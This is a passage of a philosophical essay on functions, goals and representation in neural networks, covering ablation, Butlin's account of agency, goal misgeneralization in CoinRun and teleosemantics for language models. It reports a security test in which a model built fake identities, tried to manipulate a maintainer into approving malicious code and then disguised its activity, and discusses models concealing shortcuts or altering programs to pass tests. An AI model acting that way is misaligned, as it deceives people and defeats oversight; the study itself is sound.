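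Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by the mechanisms inside it. To learn what a part does, they change its output and see how the network's behaviour changes. In an *ablation*, they remove the part's contribution, for example by setting its output to zero. They can also strengthen the output or replace it with one recorded on a different input.

Suppose that ablating a unit makes a language model bad at French. This shows that the unit affects the model's French, but not whether it stored French vocabulary, detected that the text was French, or supplied a steady signal that later parts needed for many tasks. Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role. To find the role, they recommend stating exactly what operation the part is supposed to perform, then predicting which later quantities should change when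 it is disturbed and which should not. This amounts to Cummins's third step.

Even a complete set of interventions on the finished network would not establish its history. In an example from Doolittle and Brunet, one gene makes a toxin and another makes the antidote. Deleting the antidote gene harms the cell, so the gene appears to exist to protect it. But deleting both genes does no harm, and if the toxin evolved after the antidote, selection may never have favoured the antidote gene for that protection. The gene might have spread by chance or for another reason.

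Doolittle and Brunet conclude that protection is not a selected function of the antidote gene in such a case. Under the modern history theory it is, because selection now removes any cell that loses the antidote, and so maintains the gene for its protection. The deletion experiment has the same result either way, so it cannot settle the question. Similarly, ablating part of a network does not show whether training first strengthened that part for its present effect or other parts came to depend on it later.

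### What a backup is for

Ablation can also mislead us about what a part does now, because ablating it can change how the rest of the network behaves. Hu and colleagues describe work by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda, who ablated attention heads, the components of a language model that bring information from other words in the text to the current one. They found that later components partly compensated for the ablated head, by an amount that varied from input to input. Researchers call this self-repair.

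Suppose a network's score for the right answer is 4, with 3 points from head A, 1 from other parts, and none from head B. When a researcher ablates A, B starts to supply 2 points, so the score falls only to 3. Ablating B alone leaves the score at 4, while ablating both heads reduces it to 1. Someone who ablated one head at a time would credit A with one point and B with none, although the score falls by three points when both are ablated.

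When researchers temporarily silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, its singing is disrupted immediately. If they destroy the same region permanently, the song deteriorates but then recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that the sudden silencing also upsets the circuits that normally receive the region's signals, so it makes the region look more essential than it is. Self-repair has the opposite effect, making an attention head look less important than it is.

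A part can have a function without being necessary. Cummins noted that a person's left kidney filters blood even though the right one could do so alone. The finch's recovery therefore does not show that the region had no function before the damage.

Head B is a harder case than the left kidney because it contributes nothing in the undamaged network. On the causal-role account, its function depends on what we are trying to explain. B has no function if we want to know how the intact network gets the right answer, but if we want to know how the network withstands damage, B's function is to replace the missing signal.

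On a selected-effect theory, B is for compensating only if compensating helped B persist through training. It could have helped if developers used dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units at each step. A head that compensated for the missing units would then have lowered the loss, and training would have favoured it for that. Without dropout, no units would have been missing during training, and B might have an ordinary function on other inputs, with compensation as a side effect.

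Self-repair doesn't seem to depend on dropout. In 2023 Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found it in language models trained without dropout. Rushing and Nanda traced part of it to a routine step that rescales a network's signals, enlarging the others when one disappears. That part of self-repair is probably a side effect, like the heart's thumping, and not a selected function.

### Explaining parts by their training

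Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models develop during training, thinks that interpretability researchers pay too much attention to finished networks. In her 2023 essay *Interpretability Creationism*, published in The Gradient, she recalls that Europeans once saw a bird feeding a cuckoo chick as a model of Christian hospitality. The evolutionary history of cuckoos shows that the bird is being tricked. Saphra argues that without a similar history of a network's training, researchers cannot easily tell a useful explanation from a pleasing story.

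A structure in a finished network might be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because it was useful early in training but is no longer needed. Or it might always have been a side effect. Saphra therefore asks researchers to repeat their analyses on checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) call such work *developmental interpretability* and describe it as an emerging research direction.

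In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra describes neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to only one class of picture, such as cats. When researchers prevented such neurons from developing during training, performance improved. This shows that a network can recognise cats without these neurons, even though they look necessary, which ablation after training could not have established. An ordinary network that develops them may still come to rely on them.

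Saphra also took part in a study, led by Angelica Chen, that followed components called attention heads through the training of a model that learned by filling in missing words. During a short period of training, some attention heads began to focus on words grammatically related to the current word. Immediately afterwards, the model became much better at difficult points of grammar.

The timing suggests that the heads helped the model learn grammar, but something else might have caused both changes. The team therefore suppressed the heads' new pattern during training and found that the model needed it to develop its grammatical abilities. But suppressing the pattern only briefly produced a better model, apparently because the pattern competed with other useful developments. These experiments come much closer than a single ablation to showing why training favoured the pattern.

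The Gradient's essay concedes that watching a network develop is not enough to establish causes, and that some functions are obvious without any history, as the heart's was. Saphra described practical obstacles to Quanta Magazine: companies rarely release checkpoints, and researchers can compare several training runs of a large model even less often.

It may also be unclear which component has the relevant selection history. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a network's method for a task stayed much the same through training while the components carrying it out changed. A causal-role analysis can describe the method and identify which component performs each step at a given time. A selected-effect theorist must decide whether an attention head that takes over a step inherits the old head's function or acquires its own only once training has favoured it for the new work.

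To test whether a part has a selected function, one could continue training from a checkpoint in two runs, one with the task unchanged and one with it altered so that the part's supposed effect no longer lowers the loss. If the part weakened only in the altered run, that effect had probably been maintaining it. This would be a version of Griffiths's test for recent selection, though the altered run might have to be very long if weight decay is slow.

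### From a part's function to a model's goal

Suppose an investigator finds a circuit whose removal makes a model start mentioning the shortcuts it takes. If she wants to explain the model's capacity to write reasoning that omits them, then on the causal-role account the circuit's function is to suppress those mentions. This helps her predict what will happen if developers remove the circuit. But the circuit may also help the model write briefly, and she could have chosen to explain that capacity instead. Either analysis could be correct even if the model has no goal of omitting its shortcuts or being brief.

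She could learn more from the circuit's history. If its selected function turned out to be avoiding a penalty, as it was for the silence in Google's run, she would have reason to look for other circuits that the same penalty had favoured, including some her tests had missed.

Even then, the *model* would not necessarily have the goal of avoiding penalties. The function of the plankton's sinking is probably to avoid predators, but the plankton's goal is to reach dim water. Likewise, the circuit may make certain words less likely whether or not there is a penalty.

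A researcher could look for plasticity by removing the circuit that conceals the model's shortcuts and seeing whether the model conceals them in another way. If it does, she would still have to rule out ordinary self-repair, which can be as automatic as a marble rolling back to the bottom of a bowl. The evidence would be much stronger if the model switched to a different form of concealment when the old one no longer avoided the penalty, and stopped concealing its shortcuts when there was no penalty.

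## When training gives a system a goal

A heart has a function, but nobody thinks it has a goal. Every circuit in a neural network, and some whole networks, may also have functions without having goals. So having a goal must require more than the kind of history that gives a part its function. The philosopher Fred Dretske, who imagined the car assembled by a storm, argued that genuine action requires learning. Butlin agrees but thinks the learning must be of one particular kind.

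### Dretske's three conditions

Dretske wanted to know when a system's output is an action governed by something like a thought. On his account, an output of type B is an action if it results from an internal state of type R, and

1. R-states are correlated with some feature E of the surroundings,
2. the system has learned to produce B when it is in an R-state, and
3. it learned this partly because R-states are correlated with E.

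Suppose a bird pecks at whatever it finds, and its visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. Red pellets taste good, so the bird learns to peck when it is in that state. If the state had occurred when gravel was in view instead, pecking would not have been rewarded and the bird would not have learned to do it. Dretske concluded that the state now represents red pellets, and that the bird pecks because of what the state represents.

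Without the learning requirement, plants and thermostats would be agents. Scarlet gilia flowers change colour at the height of summer, so the plant must have some internal state that correlates with the season. But evolution, not learning, connected that state to the colour change. Daniel Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning should count when evolution and design do not. Butlin grants Dretske the requirement but admits that it needs more defence. One possible defence is that an agent must have some independence from what its designers knew.

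He himself objects that the conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier, meets all three, since it learned to output "panda" in response to an internal pattern partly because that pattern correlates with the presence of pandas. Labelling a photograph would therefore count as an action. Yet AlexNet, like a heart, does not seem to pursue a goal.

### Learning from what happens next

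AlexNet's answer to one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next. Even if it did, AlexNet could not learn to give an answer for the sake of its later effects, because training compares each answer only with the correct label. In reinforcement learning, the system's next input depends partly on its last output, and success is measured over a series of steps. The system can therefore learn to take an action because of what that action makes possible later.

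Butlin builds this difference into what he calls the instrumental view. Something is an agent if and only if

1. it responds selectively to its inputs, at least some of the time, because of a process that includes learning, and
2. this process is sensitive to *instrumental value*. Information about how outputs change later inputs must influence the process, and the process must have the function of promoting a particular kind of feedback, such as reward, over whole episodes of interaction.

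He adds that agents, and only agents, have goals in the sense he is defining.

Q-learning is a good example of such a process. It is the method behind DQN, a 2015 system that learned to play Atari games about as well as people do, using only the screen and the score. The learner keeps an estimate, Q(*s*, *a*), of the total reward that will follow if it takes action *a* in state *s*. After each action it calculates an error:

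*R* + γQ(*s*′, *a*′) − Q(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward the learner just received, *s*′ is the new state, and *a*′ is the action with the highest estimate in that state. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The learner then adds a fraction of the error, set by the step size, to its old estimate.

Suppose a game starts in a room with a chest and a door. Opening the chest gives 2 points and ends the game. Going through the door gives no points, but pulling a lever in the next room gives 10 points and ends the game. γ is 0.9, the step size is 0.5, and every estimate starts at 0.

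- In the first game, the learner goes through the door. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the door's estimate stays at 0. It then pulls the lever. No state follows, so the error is 10 − 0 = 10, and the lever's estimate rises to 5.
- In the second game, it opens the chest. The error is 2, and the chest's estimate rises to 1.
- In the third game, it tries the door again. The error is now 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the door's estimate rises to 2.25.

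The door now has a higher estimate than the chest, although going through it has never earned a point directly. With practice, the door's estimate approaches 9 and the chest's approaches 2. If γ were 0, the door's estimate would stay at 0 however often the lever earned points, and the learner would choose the chest.

### Planners, slot machines and frozen networks

A system can be sensitive to instrumental value without predicting what its actions will lead to. A learner using Monte Carlo control plays many complete games, records how much reward followed each action, and comes to prefer the actions with the highest average reward. By contrast, a learner using R-Max builds tables of what each action leads to and uses them to look several steps ahead. Butlin counts both kinds of system as agents.

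He denies that a planner is one. A planner receives a complete model of its environment from a programmer and calculates the best course of action, so it learns nothing. This is hard to accept, because a planner that is moved to another square of a grid works out a new route, and so has both persistence and plasticity. The programmer who supplied the map may not have known the best route.

His conclusion about bandit problems is more convincing. In these problems, a system repeatedly chooses among options that give rewards at different rates, like a row of slot machines, and has to learn which is best. The system learns from reward, but its choices don't change the situation it faces next, so they have no later effects for it to exploit.

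Developers often train a system to a certain standard and then freeze its weights. Butlin prefers to judge whether a system is an agent by whether its outputs result from the right kind of learning, and those of a frozen system still do. If agency required the ability to learn, freezing the weights would end it. A new system acts at random, so on this view it becomes an agent only gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does.

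### A copy that behaves identically

Suppose we record what DQN does in every situation in a game, then use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. Butlin holds that the original is an agent and the copy is not. The usefulness of each move shaped the original's training directly, but it affected the copy's only by determining which examples were in the data.

Two networks can behave alike and still have different weights, so a harder case is one in which the copy happens to end up with exactly the original's weights. The two would then respond identically to every possible input, including inputs that were in neither network's training data. Intuitively, either both have goals or neither does.

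Other accounts support this intuition. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) score a system by how much more likely its behaviour would be if it came from optimising a randomly chosen reward than if it were itself chosen at random. The score depends only on behaviour, so the copy would get the same score. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) identifies agency with the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently, and identical networks must also share that ability.

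Butlin can reply that having a goal means being subject to a standard, and that such standards come from history, as the functions of organs do. He accordingly accepts that Swampman would not be an agent at first. But this does not settle the case of the copy, which does have a relevant history. It makes each move because the original made it, and the original made it because that move led to reward. On Millikan's definition, copies can inherit functions from the successful things they were copied from. And if we copy DQN's weights to another computer, the second system surely has whatever goals the first one had. If copying the weights passes on a goal, Butlin needs to explain why copying the behaviour one example at a time does not.

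A goal could mean the end state towards which behaviour is now directed, as dim water is for plankton even in a tank without fish. In that sense, two systems with identical weights in identical surroundings must have identical goals, even if they were trained differently. The goals Butlin derives from a system's history are more like functions of the system as a whole.

### Dickinson's tests on rats

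The psychologist Anthony Dickinson used a narrower idea of goal-directed action. Heyes and Dickinson held that we should explain an animal's action by its intentions only with experimental evidence that the action depends on both a belief about its outcome and a desire for that outcome. Psychologists have one test for the belief and another for the desire.

*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes the test for the belief, called *contingency degradation*. An animal first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then supply the same food whether or not it presses. Animals then press less, which suggests they had learned that pressing produced the food.

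The test for the desire is *devaluation*. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe the first version that used illness, published by Christopher Adams and Dickinson in 1981. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. Lithium chloride injections later made some of them ill when they ate the pellets, while others had the pellets and the illness at separate times. When the rats could press the lever again but got no pellets, the first group pressed it less than the second. Withholding the pellets was essential, because otherwise the rats could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty.

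A simple Q-learner fails the devaluation test. Suppose pulling the lever in our game now loses 10 points, and we repeatedly start the learner in the second room until its estimate for the lever is negative. When it returns to the first room, its estimates are still 2.25 for the door and 1 for the chest, so it goes through the door. A system that looked ahead to the lever would open the chest. DQN with frozen weights would also fail, unless something on the screen revealed the change. The contingency degradation test is easier, at least for a system that is still learning, because its estimate for waiting would gradually rise to match its estimate for pressing.

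Kool et al. (2018) accordingly treat habit as learning without a model of the environment and planning as learning with one. But DQN only resembles a creature of habit. Collingwood (2025), in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, notes that experimenters define habits as responses that form through repetition regardless of the outcome, whereas DQN's estimates come from reward.

Real rats are more complicated than either kind of learner. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Half of the rats received lithium chloride, which causes illness, immediately afterwards. The other half received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the first group performed the second action less than the other group, but performed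 the first action just as much. This is the Q-learner's pattern, with the lever revalued and the door unchanged. But in a second experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again before the test cut back on the first action too. Tasting the reward would not by itself have changed a simple Q-learner's estimate for the door. A rat that fails the test may therefore still want sugar only because it hasn't yet discovered that it no longer likes it.

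In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) treats systems like DQN as minimal agents, and suggests that systems that search ahead with a model can act for reasons. He says his account is not meant to separate goal-directed behaviour from habit, so failing Dickinson's tests does not count against DQN on his view.

### The coin and the wall

Reinforcement learning can give a system a goal other than the one its developers rewarded. In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, beside a wall. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. They then moved the coin to random places. The agents still skilfully reached the end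 of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

This is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system remains competent in new surroundings but pursues the wrong goal. It also clearly shows that a behaviour's function can differ from the agent's goal. Running right earned points only because it led to the coin, and reaching the wall was a side effect. On a selected-effect theory that includes learning, the function of running right is therefore to get the coin. But once the coin has moved, the agent's behaviour is directed at the right-hand end. Butlin's criterion correctly implies that such an agent has a goal, but it does not help us identify it, because the training rewarded the coin.

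A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), checked whether an agent trained in this way was looking for the coin. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that cycled through three rightward moves, regardless of where the coin was, collected it in 55.50%. The small difference could be because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

"Run right" and "get to the wall" fit this behaviour equally well, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. Their training method uses an actor that chooses moves and a critic that predicts reward. The critic gave its highest values just before the wall, and seeing the coin made no noticeable difference to them. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. Only the actor moves the agent, so its goal seems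 the better candidate for the agent's goal, although "as far right as possible" doesn't specify much of an end state.

In another of their games, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys by two to one in training, so it made sense to collect every key. When the team reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Training had reinforced collecting keys for its instrumental value, but the agent now pursued keys as if they were valuable in themselves.

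More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves that whether a few such levels are enough can depend on the training method. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the right and wrong goals require different behaviour in only 1% of levels. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 0.01 points on average, so training that stops within 0.02 points of the best possible average may produce that agent. The paper proposes training against an adversary that keeps choosing the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible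 score. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary moves the coin away from the wall. The paper proves that an agent that comes close enough to the ideal under this method will also do well on any other mix of the same levels. In experiments, existing versions of the method resisted goal misgeneralization better than ordinary training, but did not always prevent it. The proof also assumes that the reward is correct even in the unusual levels.

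The order of training also matters. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Most of the agents were then trained a second time, on another object. The researchers offered the agents pairs of objects in 276 new combinations, and gave each object a score for each agent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, these scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often, so the agents had fairly coherent preferences that nobody had trained directly. Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. If the two training objects shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature, so reversing the stages could change what an agent pursued.

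Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite. Their agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So there is probably no general rule about which features a network will rely on, and developers have to find out by testing.

### Language models trained on long tasks

In 2022 Butlin denied that pretrained language models are agents. During pretraining, the model's prediction of the next token does not affect the text it receives next. When people use the model afterwards, each token it produces becomes part of its next input, but it has not been trained to exploit this.

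A pretrained model is a supervised copy on a very large scale, since it learned from text in which people chose many of the words for their effects on readers. If a copy can inherit a goal, Butlin's denial is less secure than it looks. But it is unclear which goal a language model would inherit, because it imitates millions of people who wanted different things, while DQN's copy imitated only one system.

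Training now also includes more than pretraining. Brown and Young list two kinds of reinforcement learning among the usual stages of training for leading models. One uses human feedback, and the other uses rewards that a computer can verify, for example by running tests on the model's code.

How Butlin's criterion applies to a model that only answers single questions depends on what we count as an output. If the whole answer is one output, the training is like a bandit problem, because the answer earns a reward and does not affect the next question. If each token is an output, earlier tokens affect later inputs and the reward is for the whole series of tokens.

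Long tasks remove most of this doubt. Suppose a model has to repair a program and gets a reward only if the finished version passes its tests. It runs the program, reads the error message, opens the file responsible and edits it. Running the program earns no reward, but it produces an input the model needs. If training then makes every step of a successful attempt more likely, it works much like Monte Carlo control. This case meets both of Butlin's conditions, so by his criterion the model is an agent, and it remains one after its developers freeze and release it. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, similarly calls reinforcement learning algorithms the basis for agency in artificial systems.

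Some recent AI behaviour looks instrumental. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a cyber-security test that the UK's AI Security Institute ran on Mythos 5, an unreleased Anthropic model. The model researched the people who maintained some software, created several fake identities, and tried to manipulate one maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Creating the fake identities looks instrumental because they are useful only for what they make possible later.

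On Butlin's view, though, such behaviour alone does not show that the model was acting as an agent. Pretraining includes plenty of text about fraud, and the model might have been imitating it. Butlin suggests in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that some states in language models that seem to represent things as good or bad come more from modelling personas, the characters a model can play, than from reinforcement learning. A model trained with both pretraining and reinforcement learning may therefore produce some outputs because they led to reward and others because a character would produce them, and many outputs will have both causes.

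Even if the model is an agent, its goal may not be the one its developers intended. Passing the tests and repairing the program usually go together, as the wall and the coin did. To separate them, a researcher could give the model a faulty test that a correct program would fail. A model that aims for a working program should leave the program alone and report the test, while one that aims to pass would change the program to satisfy the test. The researcher could then apply Dickinson's idea by telling the model that nobody will run the tests. If it still breaks the program to satisfy them, the behaviour is more like a habit than the pursuit of a passing score.

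Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue against presuming that agents built from language models can sustain coherent goals, because they inherit the models' unpredictability and tendency to make things up, and users can still talk them out of their restrictions. This objection does not affect Butlin's criterion, since he does not require a goal to last. It matters more on Nagel's view. A coding model might recover from every error message but abandon its task when it reads a stray comment in a file saying to stop. It would then be persistent against only one of these two kinds of disturbance.

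## How an inner state can represent a goal

A coding model that recovers from every error message behaves as if it had a working program in mind. Okasha suggests that describing goal-directed processes in this way may be close to the truth in general. They may share an inner state, which need not be conscious, that represents the goal and helps cause the behaviour. The simplest such system compares this state with its actual condition, then changes its condition until the two match.

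The proposal keeps the best part of Mayr's program view, that the goal is already inside the organism, so it accounts equally well for goals that don't exist. A salmon can have a state that represents a dried-up stream, much as a person can hope to meet a unicorn.

Okasha is not sure that the proposal covers every case. It would cover a developing tadpole only if the tadpole's genes represented the adult frog, which is controversial. An animal can also behave as if it represents a goal when it does not. Portia spiders take detours to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, and they seem to scan the terrain first as if planning a route. Experiments have shown that they only follow a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of vision, which happens to produce the most direct route. To tell the real cases from the apparent ones, we need to know what makes a state a representation.

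### Why correlation is not enough

Fire causes smoke, so the two are correlated and smoke carries information about fire. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* why most philosophers think representation requires more than this. A representation can be wrong, and correlation alone provides no standard for counting a state as wrong.

If an inner state represented whatever it correlated with best, you could never mistake one thing for another, as an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. Out of the corner of your eye, you see some crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. The paper has set off a brain state that normally occurs when you see cats. If that state represented its best correlate, it would represent something like "a cat or a cat-like piece of paper". The paper would fit that description, and so would anything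 else that set off the state.

*Teleosemantics* is the theory that a state's content, meaning what it represents, depends on functions. On most versions, these are selected functions. For example, your visual system has the function of producing a certain state in response to cats, because evolution or learning favoured that response. If a piece of paper triggers the state instead, the system has failed in the same sense that a diseased kidney fails. This standard of failure is a fact about history and doesn't imply that anyone *ought* to do anything.

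A state can even be wrong most of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, since a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator. Suppose a rabbit's alarm state occurs 100 times and a fox is present five of those times. The state correlates much better with rustling grass than with foxes. But selection favoured it because it helped rabbits escape foxes, so it represents a predator, and the other 95 alarms are false.

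The theory inherits the difficulties of selected functions, including the frog's indeterminate target and the verdict on Swampman.

### Direction of fit

According to Papineau in *Teleosemantics*, truth conditions are what all representations have in common. Each representation divides the possibilities into those that would make it true and those that would make it false. This suits beliefs and maps better than goals, because a person in Oslo who wants to be in Lisbon hasn't made a mistake about where she is.

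A belief should fit the world, whereas a goal is satisfied when the world comes to fit it. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated it in 1957 with a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may contain the same words, but if both say "butter" and the man has bought margarine, the shopper's mistake is in what he bought and the detective's is in what he wrote.

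A thermostat has one state that represents the room's current temperature and another that represents a goal. Suppose the room is at 17°C, and the thermometer and the dial both show 20°C. The thermometer is wrong, but the dial isn't, because it shows the temperature that the heating should bring the room to.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls the two kinds of content *indicative* and *imperative*, and notes that some representations have both. Millikan named these pushmi-pullyu representations. A honeybee's dance, for instance, indicates where nectar is and sends other bees to fetch it.

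According to teleosemantics, a state represents a goal if its function is to guide the system into bringing that goal about. But having such a function isn't enough to make a state a representation. The electrical impulse that makes heart muscle contract has the function of producing a contraction, but calling it a representation of a contraction explains nothing further. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, observes that philosophers have concentrated on states that describe the world, and asks what makes a state that shapes what a system does (a *directive* state) a representation.

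To represent a goal, an inner state may have to work together with information about the world. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes goals as states that combine flexibly with world knowledge to organise behaviour. An animal whose goal is to reach water turns left if it has learned that the river is on the left, and right if it has learned the opposite. The heart's impulse lacks this flexibility. Abel and Ho also ask when different goal representations capture the same behaviour. An agent that represents "be at (5, 5)" and one that represents "reduce the distance to (5, 5)" might make the same moves on an open grid.

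Many goals are too new for selection to have favoured them. For example, someone may be the first person to want to cross Lisbon on a unicycle. Millikan's concept of derived functions can cover such cases. If selection favoured our capacity to form intentions because intentions guide us to the ends they specify, each new intention inherits the function of bringing about the end it specifies.

### Demski's definition

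In Demski's short version of teleosemantics, a symbol means whatever some process optimized it to reflect accurately. A map and a city carry equal information about each other, but on this view the map is about the city, and not the reverse, because the map-maker adjusted the map to fit the city.

The definition also separates what words mean from what they suggest. If a friend blurts out that your hair is a mess, you may conclude that she is annoyed with you. But her words mean that your hair is a mess, because she chose them to fit the state of your hair.

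Demski accepts that this account covers only one direction of fit, since nobody optimizes a goal to reflect how things already are. A natural counterpart would be that a goal state means whatever the system optimizes the *world* to match, while leaving the state alone. If a thermostat's dial turned itself down to 17°C in a 17°C room, it would match the room, but it would be measuring the temperature instead of setting a target.

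### Whether a language model's states concern the world

Pretraining adjusts a language model only to lower its loss at predicting text. Butlin concluded in 2021 that the functions a model acquires this way concern only text, though he has since modified his position. Grindrod still defends this conclusion about pretraining in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024). He imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing. The model would presumably learn to predict this text well, so he thinks learning to predict text is the wrong kind of learning to give a model functions that concern the world.

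Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that predicting the next token is not enough by itself, but they think fine-tuning on human feedback can supply what is missing. They first argue that a text-only model has the right kind of causal connection to the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because they learned about it from others. Training text connects a model to uranium in a similar way.

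The model still needs a standard that depends on the world. In fine-tuning, people rank a model's answers partly by whether they are true, so whether "The capital of Australia is Canberra" earns a reward depends on Australia, not just on which words usually follow which. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the model acquires the function of producing true statements, so a false one misrepresents the world. They suggest more tentatively that worked examples in a prompt can have a similar effect while the prompt lasts. Surprisingly, their argument favours some text-only models over CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, because they see nothing in CLIP's training that would give it such a function.

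Grindrod replies that GPT-3 was already impressive without this procedure, so it would be odd if something so marginal made the difference between having content and lacking it. But a part's function doesn't have to depend on how impressive the part is. The first feathers that selection favoured for flight were probably almost identical to feathers it had favoured only for warmth.

A more serious difficulty is that the people ranking the answers reward what they *believe* to be true. If they can't tell a false answer from a true one, training favours whatever wins their approval. On Demski's definition, an answer that training had shaped only to win approval would not be about Australia. But when people check the answers, truth helps to cause the approval, and a selected-effect theorist can count both being true and winning approval as functions of the answer. Rewards from running a program's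 tests avoid this problem because they depend on what the program does, not on what anyone thinks of it.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that any training that lowers a loss can provide the necessary functions, and that representing the world can be a means of predicting text. For example, some internal model of physics helps a system continue a physics textbook accurately. Grindrod's artificial language doesn't refute this, because text that refers to nothing gives a system no world to represent, whereas the contents of a physics textbook depend heavily on how physical things behave.

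Goldstein and Levinstein's main example is Othello-GPT, a language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers trained a *probe*, a separate classifier that predicts specific information from a model's internal activity. From Othello-GPT's activity, the probe classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7%. When the researchers edited the activity to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. The model was therefore using this information, and the probe had not merely computed it. But Goldstein and Levinstein admit that Othello's rules are rather like a grammar, so the case is weaker evidence that language models represent the world outside games.

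Probes can also read the locations of real cities from a language model's activity. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, draws on Shea's work to argue that a match between a model's activity and a map counts as representation only if it explains how the system succeeds at a task, since such matches are easy to find. In a rat's brain, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to be active together, and in some models of route-planning the rat uses this pattern to find the shortest way to a goal. In a language model, the match with geography could be a by-product of a match with text, where the names of neighbouring cities probably often appear together. If the model's task is only to continue text, the match with text may be enough to explain its success, but if the task is to give people correct directions,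 the explanation also has to mention where the cities are.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that a state's content depends on what the system is set up to do with it as well as on what produces it.

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, thinks this appeal to use is a problem for teleosemantics. Selection can give a state content only if other parts of the system already use it to guide behaviour in an organised way. Wu argues that a system with this organisation already has representations. Teleosemantics might then explain what a state represents, but not how a system first came to represent anything, which is what is in doubt with language models.

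The first use could be cruder than Wu supposes. In a network with random starting weights, a unit may happen to correlate slightly with the colour of an Othello square and also affect the predicted move. If that lowers the loss, training strengthens the connection. The unit affected the output before doing so was its function, much as the first heart could pump before pumping was its function. Wu could reply that this produces only a *statistical encoding*, a compressed record of patterns in the data. For Wu, full representation requires that an error count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just to an observer. A frog that keeps snapping at pellets may not meet this demanding standard either.

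### Finding a represented goal in a network

A model's statements about its goals are weak evidence that its inner states represent those goals. Grindrod thinks a model's words can be meaningful because they belong to a language people already use, even if nothing inside the model has content of its own. On that view, "I want to win" is meaningful when a model produces it, but it doesn't show that any inner state represents winning.

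Experiments on salmon provide better evidence. In the 1970s, Arthur Hasler and colleagues exposed young hatchery salmon to an artificial chemical. When the fish later returned to breed, most of those the team recaptured had entered a stream scented with the same chemical, so changing what the fish remembered had changed where they went.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for something similar in GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model. The researchers gave the model text versions of grids with walls and told it to reach a goal square, one move at a time. They then used a probe to reconstruct a map of each grid from the model's activity. The maps were blurry, but even on 15-by-15 grids, they placed the goal on average less than two squares from its true position.

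About 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed maps. An average of 57.9% of its mistakes on the real grids would have been correct on the reconstructed maps, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal using an inaccurate representation of the grid. Some of these matches must be luck, because two of the four possible moves often lead towards a given square. The real grids also predicted the moves slightly better than the reconstructed maps, at about 87%.

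The team then replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Replacing activity in a single layer, at the positions where the probe had found the map, didn't change the model's choices. They changed only when the team replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it chose a move. But replacing everything the model has computed about a grid is similar to showing it another grid. Arghal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet established a causal link between the map and the moves.

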